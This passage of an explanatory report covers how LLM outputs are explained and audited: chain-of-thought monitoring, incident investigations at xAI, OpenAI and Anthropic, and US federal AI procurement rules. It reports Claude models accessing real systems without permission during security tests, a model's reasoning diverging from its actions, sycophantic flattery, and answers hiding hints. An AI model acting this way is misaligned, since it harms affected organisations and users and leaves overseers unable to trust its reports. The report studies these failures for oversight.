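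METR also built a detector, a model that read the problem and the working and judged whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. A flag is less likely to be right when clue use is rare. If 100 answers in 10,000 relied on a clue, the detector would flag about 99 of them along with about 376 that didn't, so only about one flag in five would be right. That is good enough to choose answers for a person to check, but not to decide whether any particular answer relied on a clue.

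OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports METR's general point with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought could predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it had used a hint, much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing. One test of whether models cater to the user's views was an exception, with very low scores. OpenAI has since released much of the test material and added results to the system cards of models up to GPT-5.4.

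This defence of chain of thought is weakest for short answers. Copying a balance from a statement into a summary requires no written working, so it is more like METR's easy clues than its hard ones. METR's detector did well even on easy clues, probably because a model that has used a clue skips the long calculation an honest solution requires. But in the benefits file, copying the wrong balance takes no more working than copying the right one, so a reader can't detect the error from a missing calculation.

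The office could still instruct the model to list every statement with its date and balance, name the one that applies, and only then write the summary. If the model lists both balances and picks £11,200, the reader can see where it went wrong. If it lists only the March statement, the reader can see that it skipped the other one, but not why. In either case the list is useful because a caseworker can compare it with the file, even if it isn't a faithful account of the computation.

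Models can also do more without written working than they used to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one test without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. METR's reassuring result covers tasks that a model can't do without written working, and fewer administrative decisions are likely to fall into that group with each new model.

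### How much of the reasoning reaches the reader

Most people who use a chatbot or an office product read the answer rather than the working. Young searched both for words that refer to the hint, a cruder method than the Claude judge. On average the working mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the answer about 28.6%. The models differed widely:

| Model | Working judged faithful by Claude | Working mentions hint | Answer mentions hint |
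|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Young describes the gap as suppression. That may be too strong, since the models were prompted to select one option and had little reason to discuss where their choice came from. Either way, the two models with the most faithful working almost never mentioned the hint in their answers, so an office that stores only the answers would lose most of what the working could have revealed.

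Asking a follow-up question recovers some of this. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning the model wrote before replying to the follow-up than when they saw only the reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and concludes that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user". An official who types "Why did you recommend refusal?" into a vendor's product usually gets only the reply.

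Many vendors don't show customers the original working. In *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, the recent Claude models and all the closed GPT and Gemini models tested exposed only a summary. The working may already leave out the deciding factor, and the summary may then drop it even when the working includes it. Suppose the working mentions the factor in 70% of cases and the summary keeps it in 80% of those. The customer would see it in 56% of cases, and in the rest couldn't tell whether the working or the summary had left it out.

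This problem affected the replication too. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most others and rarely seemed to mention them, but the researchers had only summaries, so they couldn't tell whether the models or the summaries had left the hints out. OpenAI could find out because it holds the full text. Anyone who asks a vendor for a summary of a model's steps, as one federal contract clause proposed, should therefore also ask whether the vendor keeps the original and who may inspect it.

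### Can a model notice its own activations?

All these tests compare a model's words with its behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic also ran experiments comparing a model's words with its activations, to study introspection, the ability to report on one's own internal states. Conversation alone can't show whether a model is introspecting, because an accurate report and a plausible invention can read the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore planted something in the model's activations for it to report.

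The researchers found the pattern of activations that represents a known concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model about its internal state. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model couldn't get it by reading, the shortcut that makes activation oracles hard to trust. In some cases the model detected the added concept and named it correctly. Models also showed some ability to recall earlier internal states and to distinguish them from the text they had read.

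This happened only about 20% of the time under the best conditions, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, and the models often added details that the researchers could not verify. Still, the finding shows that a model's account of itself can draw on its activations and not only on what people tend to write. This is some reason to think developers might one day train models to give better accounts.

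For now, a model's report about itself doesn't help much with a disputed decision. The researchers could pick out the correct reports because they knew which concept they had planted. An official doesn't know which concepts were active in the model, so they can't tell a correct report from an invented one. The model in the experiment also had to name only a concept that was present in its activations, while the applicant wants to know what caused the wrong balance to appear in the summary. A model could report correctly that it was "thinking about savings" and still be wrong about why it used the March figure.

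### People misreport their reasons too

People can't reliably explain their own choices either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. They talked about the quality of the stockings when explaining their choice. None of them mentioned position, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

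This closely resembles the hint experiment, with position in place of the hint. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using common ideas about what causes such choices. That is much like a model writing what people usually write about refused applications. A caseworker who refuses an applicant may likewise be influenced by the missed appointment and sincerely believe that only the savings mattered. So the argument for human decision-makers can't be that they know their own reasons accurately.

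A better argument is that other people can question them and hold them responsible. At an appeal, a tribunal can ask the caseworker which statement she used and compare her answer with her notes. She may be mistaken about her motives, but she knows she could lose her job for answering falsely, and the reason she gives commits her to treating the next applicant the same way. The judge in Virginia who tossed a coin lost his place on the bench. A model has no job to lose, and if the official asks it the same question tomorrow, it may give a different reason and won't have access to the first one unless the software supplies it.

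The office and the vendor can still be held responsible for using the model, but they can testify only to what they tested, what they logged and why they think the decision was right, not to the model's reasons. Overnight, the office can have the model decide the same file 400 times with the note about the missed appointment and 400 times without it. A caseworker couldn't repeat the decision this way, because they would remember their earlier attempts. Comparing the model's decisions would give better evidence about the note's effect than anything the model writes when the official asks about it.

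## How xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for outputs that went wrong

When a chatbot's output goes wrong, its developer can investigate far more than the benefits office could. It has the logs, the training data and earlier versions of the model, and it can run the same prompt thousands of times. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published accounts of such failures since 2025. They reached most of their conclusions by comparing versions of a model, or by changing its input and counting the resulting outputs. Only one of these accounts, by Anthropic, used tools that read the model's activations, and Anthropic treated those results as weak evidence.

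### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI also admitted that someone had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

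A changed system prompt is the easiest kind of cause to establish because the prompt is ordinary text. xAI could compare the versions from before and after the change, restore the old one and see whether the replies stopped. But it did not disclose who made the change or exactly what it was. When users asked Grok for the wording, it gave one, but a model's account of itself is not reliable evidence. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

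xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts so that anyone could review changes. In July the published prompts turned out to be an incomplete record. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The new public line was an obvious suspect, but xAI blamed other instructions. Its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), explained that a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

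xAI traced the posts to three of those lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". One told Grok not to be afraid "to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

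The timing supports this account. But xAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often such posts appeared with and without each line, or whether the public line about political incorrectness contributed. The statement also didn't explain why nobody had caught the problem beforehand. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked xAI what tests it completes before an update and whether it had followed a different process in May.

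Musk gave a different explanation on 12 July, writing that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). The two explanations could both be right. Removing an instruction from the prompt while keeping the model fixed can show that the instruction made the difference in this model, but the same instruction might be harmless in a model with different training. The cause matters to buyers because xAI can repair a prompt in minutes but would have to retrain a model, and critics already complain that federal use of Grok breaches neutrality rules.

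### What 38 runs out of 50 can show

An invented example shows how prompt ablation works. An investigator suspects that one instruction makes a chatbot use an offensive phrase. She keeps the model, the settings and the user's post the same, then runs the prompt 50 times with the instruction and 50 times without it. The phrase appears in 38 runs (76%) with the instruction and 2 runs (4%) without it.

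If the instruction had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a trillion tries. By a standard calculation, the true difference is probably between 56 and 82 percentage points. The instruction clearly makes the phrase more common in this situation, but 12 of the 50 runs with the instruction didn't contain it. The phrase also appeared twice without the instruction, so something else can produce it too.

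Suppose a user has a screenshot of one reply that contains the phrase, and the logged prompt includes the instruction. Out of every 100 runs with the instruction, about 76 contain the phrase. At most about 4 of those would have contained it anyway, because the phrase appears in about 4 of every 100 runs without the instruction. So the chance that this reply depended on the instruction is at least 72 in 76, or about 95%. With only 50 runs of each version, that chance could be as low as about 80%.

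That is a strong result about replies of this type, but the 100 runs don't show whether the reply in the screenshot is an exception. The figure also depends on testing the right conditions. If the user's thread was already full of hateful posts, the phrase might appear in 90% of runs with the instruction and 60% without it. The minimum chance that the reply depended on the instruction would then fall to 30 in 90, or a third. The counts also don't show how the instruction affected the computation inside the model.

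Removing one line at a time can miss a cause. If either of two lines is enough to produce the phrase, deleting one changes nothing, and the investigator would wrongly rule out both. Three suspect lines have eight combinations, and testing each one 50 times takes 400 runs. A system prompt of 40 lines has about a trillion combinations, so investigators have to choose which ones to test.

### Why the original run is hard to repeat

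A developer might test one reply more directly by rerunning it with the same random draws but without the instruction, and seeing what changed. This relies on exact replay, which can fail even with randomness off. Thinking Machines found that the order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many other requests it is handling, and that order can alter the output.

If a server rounds to three significant digits after each step, the sum of 1,000, 4 and 4 depends on the order of addition. From left to right, the server gets 1,004, rounds it to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server with few requests may split one long sum among several processor cores so that none sit idle, while a busy server gives each core whole sums. This changes the order of addition, so the same sum can come out slightly differently.

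The server would produce the same text again if it received exactly the same set of requests together. To reproduce an output, a vendor would therefore have to log and rerun the requests other customers were making at that moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS conference paper, reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also change responses significantly. In reasoning models, a small difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought.

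Vendors can avoid much of this if they prepare. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running LLMs, that builds on Thinking Machines' fix. The mode can't help with replies that a vendor generated before switching it on. A perfect replay is also of limited use once the investigator deletes an instruction. Once one word of the reply changes, the old random draws apply to new choices, so a single edited replay is little better than a fresh sample.

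Bugs in the software that runs a model can also cause bad outputs. In August and early September 2025, some Claude users got worse answers than usual, and a few may have seen Thai characters in replies to English questions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed these problems to infrastructure bugs. One bug initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, but this rose to 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another bug appeared or disappeared depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

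Anthropic's privacy controls made the investigation harder because they limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company could not reproduce one of the bugs on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. A misconfigured server had caused Claude to switch to Thai, and asking Claude why it had switched would not have revealed this.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI also reversed a change before it could fully explain it. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

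The simplest way to link a problem to an update is to give the old and new versions of the model the same prompts and count how often the problem appears in each. The previous GPT-4o gave more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery. But the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, so this comparison alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

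In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. During training, several reward signals rate each answer, and highly rated answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. With the same scores but each signal counting for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

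OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It published no experiment that retrained the model without one of the changes. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model, and training them costs far more than running eight prompts.

OpenAI was more definite about why it missed the problem. The results of its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. This part of the account is easier to trust than the theory about reward signals because it concerns decisions people made and could document.

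A year later, OpenAI traced a more trivial habit much further. Its models had begun to use goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI compared groups of users and found the habit concentrated among those who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

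The Nerdy personality's system prompt could have explained this, so OpenAI also checked the training. It compared answers to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the personality's reward signal favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers without them. The habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks it spread partly because the company reused the model's own answers as training data.

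This is much better evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, because it identifies one reward signal and shows that the signal favoured the unwanted words. It still explains only a tendency across a huge number of replies, not why a particular reply mentioned a goblin. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, so if the tendency disappears, it will be hard to tell which change worked.

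### Searching the training data

OpenAI could search its own training data for goblins, but outsiders can do this only if a developer publishes the data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research organisation, publishes the training data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace*, a 2025 paper by Ai2 researchers Liu, Blanton and colleagues, describes a tool that searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training text for passages that match an answer word for word.

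The tool uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, it finds where the phrase would fall in the index and checks the neighbouring entries, as a person would with a dictionary. It keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

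In one case, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in OLMo's training data. A user can open the original web page and judge whether it is trustworthy. The tool can also show that a seemingly original phrase, or a step in a calculation, appeared in the training data.

A match doesn't show that the document caused the output. Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way, or as evidence that the answer is true. The model might have written the same words without that document, and documents that share no phrase with the answer may have influenced it more. To test the effect directly, a developer would have to retrain the model without the document. Influence functions estimate this effect mathematically, but they take too much computation for trillions of tokens.

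Word-for-word matches also tend to miss a model's decision, which is the part of an answer people most want explained. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by an OLMo model. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and 1% in the decision itself, although a decision also has fewer words to match. Small edits can also hide a source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method on code passages longer than 15 tokens, because renamed variables broke up the matching text.

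Only someone with access to Grok's training data could use this kind of search to check whether the data contained the "garbage" Musk complained about. The search would not help the benefits applicant, because the £11,200 came from her own file.

### Why Claude models acted on real systems

The most detailed of these investigations is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026. Four Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they acted against them.

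Anthropic first said, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), that the models had apparently acted because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as some of them had written in their working. In September it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

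The company could reconsider because it had kept full transcripts of the runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. But its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A later scan of 481 million found all four and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's most useful method was to resample edited transcripts, which is prompt ablation in the middle of a long task. Researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, edit what the model has just seen, let it continue many times and count what it does. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed access to it. Researchers tested which of these two beliefs affected its behaviour:

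| What the researchers added to the transcript | Runs in which the model still accessed the system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior changed a lot when it had evidence that it lacked permission, but barely changed when it had more evidence that the company was real. After the notice, most of its remaining access was to read information rather than change it. This is good evidence that Opus 4.7 continued because it assumed it had permission.

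Anthropic was most worried by a case in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated only about 1% that way. The model could evidently recognise the signs but didn't do so during its task.

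At one decision point, extra evidence that the system was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. Its stated belief therefore seems to explain its actions poorly. Only an explicit statement that the connection led to the live internet stopped the planned action, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

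Resampling also showed that an internal research model was much less careful than its original transcript suggested. In that run, the model recognised a real company and stopped. When researchers reran it from the same point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. Adding a sentence to its reasoning saying that the situation was real raised the figure to 100%. But the figure also rose to 14% with a neutral sentence, which showed the researchers that inserting any sentence might affect the result.

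Anthropic also used NLAs, the tools that turn activations into written descriptions, to examine 234 steps at which Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the description suggested that the surroundings were real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found signs of words such as "perhaps" more often than in a control (11.6% of positions against 8.2%). These results hint at unstated doubts, but NLA descriptions can contain fabricated details, and Anthropic considers the evidence inconclusive on its own.

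Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That trust is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's mistake in July. Mythos 5's answers also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when researchers described the question as private (27% against 13%), so they depended on who it was told would read them. An automated monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, and about half when it could not. The resampling results deserve more weight because they measure what the models did, although the edited transcripts still contained earlier bad behaviour that may have encouraged more of it.

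Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It was confident that this behaviour was misaligned, but less sure what the models had believed. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

Anthropic found no single cause in training. Its best clue came from comparing the released Mythos 5 with a version that shared its early training but was then trained on more exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model had a median score of 4 and the other version 2. The exercises may not account for the whole difference, because Anthropic had also added a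 penalty for unnecessary questions to the released model. Anthropic had removed early versions of the exercises before release, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the removal a mistake.

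## The White House budget office's memo on what vendors must disclose

A federal agency that buys an LLM must ask the vendor for documents about the model, but doesn't have to ask why the model gave any particular answer. The requirement goes back to 23 July 2025, when the White House released the Action Plan and President Trump signed Executive Order 14319. In the order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he told agency heads to buy only LLMs that developers had built in line with two principles:

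- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

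Anyone can check whether a model follows the first principle by comparing its answers with the facts, but the second is much harder to check because it depends partly on what the developer intended.

A White House order told the budget office to write guidance that allowed for "technical limitations". Vendors could be open about any ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies were to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the breach, the vendor pays for removing the model. Members of the public cannot sue under the order.

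### What agencies must ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principles into contract requirements in memorandum M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must request the four minimum items whenever they seek bids for an LLM. They can also request the enhanced items if the planned use calls for more assurance, such as when the public will use the model.

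| Disclosure | Level | What it could reveal about one disputed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Minimum | Whether the developer advises against this use |
| Model, system or data card | Minimum | Known weaknesses, a training summary and test scores |
| User resources, such as tutorials | Minimum | Whether the user asked in a recommended way |
| Feedback channel | Minimum | Nothing, but the user can report the answer |
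| Training actions that affect accuracy | Enhanced | Possible causes of a general tendency |
| System prompt | Enhanced | An instruction that may have shaped the answer |
| Content filters | Enhanced | Whether the vendor restricts this type of output |
| Bias tests and their methods | Enhanced | How often the model favours one side |
| Source citation features | Enhanced | Sources that the reader can check |
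| Changes by a reseller or other third party | Enhanced | Whether someone other than the developer altered the model's behaviour |

Agencies can also ask whether any training took place outside the United States and whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules.

OMB advises agencies to avoid, "where practicable", requirements that would force a vendor to reveal its model's weights. Few agencies could do much with the weights, and system prompts and test results are easier to use. But the advice makes it less likely that an agency will get a mechanistic explanation. Bau and colleagues had proposed letting researchers inspect activations on secure machines without giving them the weights, but OMB did not adopt that option.

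OMB tells agencies to label the relevant disclosures as material to eligibility and payment, which supports termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note for clients, adds that a vendor could also face liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Misreporting bias tests is probably riskier for a vendor than a single biased answer.

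Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies and give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memo does not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. It also exempts models under free open-source licences and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administration. It expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

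### What older federal rules ask about a single output

None of the ten items in the table explains why a model produced a specific output. The citation feature comes closest because it gives the reader a source to check. A citation can justify an answer, but the model may have produced the claim without relying on the cited source. The list also omits a record of the run, which vendors can supply and which is the most useful evidence in a dispute.

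Agencies must also follow older rules, some of which come closer to addressing single outputs. In December 2020, Trump issued Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to ensure that experts, users and others can understand an AI application's operations and outcomes "sufficiently" and "as appropriate". The order doesn't define how much understanding is sufficient. A separate principle states that the relevant inputs and outputs of particular applications should be "well documented and traceable", again as appropriate and as far as practicable. This principle calls for records, so an agency could meet it by keeping good logs.

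OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (April 2025), is a memo on how agencies use AI. It classes a use as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. A US version of the benefits office would almost certainly qualify if its staff based refusals on the model's recommendations. The office would have to test the model before using it, monitor it afterwards, train the people who interpret its output and provide human oversight. An agency without access to the model's internals can test it by sending queries and observing the answers.

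The refused applicant would also be entitled to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". A reviewer who opened her file would find the September statement and could reverse the refusal without knowing why the model had used the March one. OMB tells agencies to aim for models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible", but this is a general policy goal and doesn't require anyone to explain a decision. OMB also defines traceability more narrowly than the 2020 order does, as an agency's ability to track and audit *datasets*.

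OMB's companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), comes closest to requiring a reason for an output. A footnote defines explainability as an agency's ability to "provide evidence or reasons for system output". An agency could meet this definition by citing a bank statement as evidence, without explaining the model's computation. Even so, OMB only encourages agencies to prioritise documentation that supports explainability, and only "where appropriate".

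OMB is firmer about testing. Contracts must let the agency monitor the system regularly. When the agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself, which the vendor should not have access to. The vendor must provide the access and time for this evaluation. Alternatively, the agency can let the vendor run the tests under close monitoring and require results detailed enough to verify.

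### When a user reports one answer as biased

Suppose an agency employee asks a chatbot for a short speech in favour of stricter voter ID laws. The chatbot writes the speech but adds a paragraph of objections that the employee didn't ask for, and the employee reports the answer as biased.

The vendor could investigate with paired prompts, two requests that are identical except for the political side they take. It would run the employee's request 50 times, run a request for a speech against the laws 50 times, and count the speeches in each set that contain unrequested objections. If the counts are 30 and 28, the model treats the two sides about equally here and generally tends to hedge. If they are 40 and 5, the model treats the two requests differently. Rickman's study of care records used the same method but varied the person's gender instead of the political side.

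One topic can't show whether the model leans in general, so the vendor also needs pairs of requests on many different subjects. Suppose it writes 200 pairs, and people who don't know the test's purpose judge which reply in each pair is more helpful. They see no difference in 150 pairs. In the other 50, the conservative request gets the worse reply 38 times and the progressive one 12 times. If the model had no lean, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 times in 10,000. The vendor should conclude that the model leans against conservative requests, by a net 26 pairs out of 200, or 13%. It still can't conclude that the lean caused the reported answer, because the model sometimes did worse on the progressive request too.

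Finding no lean wouldn't prove the employee wrong either. If a model with no overall lean writes a slanted answer by chance once in 1,000 replies, an agency whose staff ask it 100,000 questions a month will get about 100 slanted answers. Some will slant left and others right, but each employee who reports one sees only that answer.

Paired prompts work well when both requests deserve the same treatment, as with two persuasive speeches. They are harder to use on questions of fact. A model should respond differently when asked for evidence that the climate is warming than when asked for evidence that it isn't, because the evidence heavily favors warming. Treating the two requests identically would violate the truth-seeking principle. Someone therefore has to decide which differences the facts justify, and people who disagree about politics will sometimes disagree about that.

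A vendor that writes its own pairs could also choose easy ones or train the model on them. The agency can already prevent this under M-25-22 by writing pairs that the vendor never sees.

The agency also needs the exact wording of the disputed exchange, which it may not have kept. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or answer becomes one depends on how the agency uses it, such as relying on it for a decision. An employee's discarded draft of a speech and any earlier messages that influenced it might well be gone by the time anyone investigates.

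### Why one answer can't show intent

Even a clear lean would not show that the developer broke the rule against "intentionally" encoding political judgments. At least four things could have led to the unrequested objections:

- a line in the system prompt that tells the model to add opposing views on voting law
- human raters who preferred cautious answers on this subject during training
- training text in which arguments for voter ID usually appear beside rebuttals
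- the random draw

The speech could be identical in each case. The first is a deliberate instruction, though its author may have seen it as balance. The second could be deliberate or not, depending on what the developer told the raters. The last two require no political purpose.

Developers have built models with many tendencies that nobody seems to have wanted, such as ChatGPT's use of goblin metaphors. *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the choice of data, the fine-tuning and the system prompt all affect outputs in ways that are poorly understood and can be difficult to control.

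People have intent, so the evidence for it is in what they wrote and decided: system prompts, guidelines for raters, training specifications and records of who approved a change. An agency can get some of this through the enhanced disclosures. An explicit partisan instruction in a system prompt would be strong evidence of partisan intent, but finding no such instruction would be weaker evidence that the intent was absent, because a developer could train the same preference into the model.

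In the order, the White House complained of a model that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but complied when the request concerned people of other races. Comparing the responses to such paired prompts shows unequal treatment, but not whether someone chose it or whether a filter against racist content was too broad.

### How agencies have applied the memo

The Department of Energy mostly removed the need to show intent in its contract clause, issued on 8 May 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline. Under the department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), neutrality means that the system's default answers must not consistently lean towards or against any party, ideology or point of view. A vendor could breach that through an accident of training, and a test with 200 paired prompts could show it. Intent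 still matters in one phrase, which bars the system from intentionally embedding partisan framing in answers to general factual questions.

The clause requires several things that OMB left optional or didn't list. The vendor must run documented bias tests on government-approved question sets, with paired prompts "where feasible", and provide summary results on request. It must also disclose influential system prompts if asked, recheck the system each year, and offer features for logging and auditing interactions. With those logs, an official could at least recover the voter ID exchange and run it again.

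The Department of Energy can demand corrections, at the vendor's expense, for "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies or "material instances of systematic bias", but a single bad answer doesn't put the vendor in breach. If the vendor materially breaks the clause, the department must give it written notice and time to fix the problem before withholding payment, suspending parts of the system or moving towards termination. The department also requires an assessment of each system's impact before purchase, including its "explainability requirements", but doesn't define those requirements.

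The clause does not yet cover management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says applying the policy to research raises complications and that further guidance will follow.

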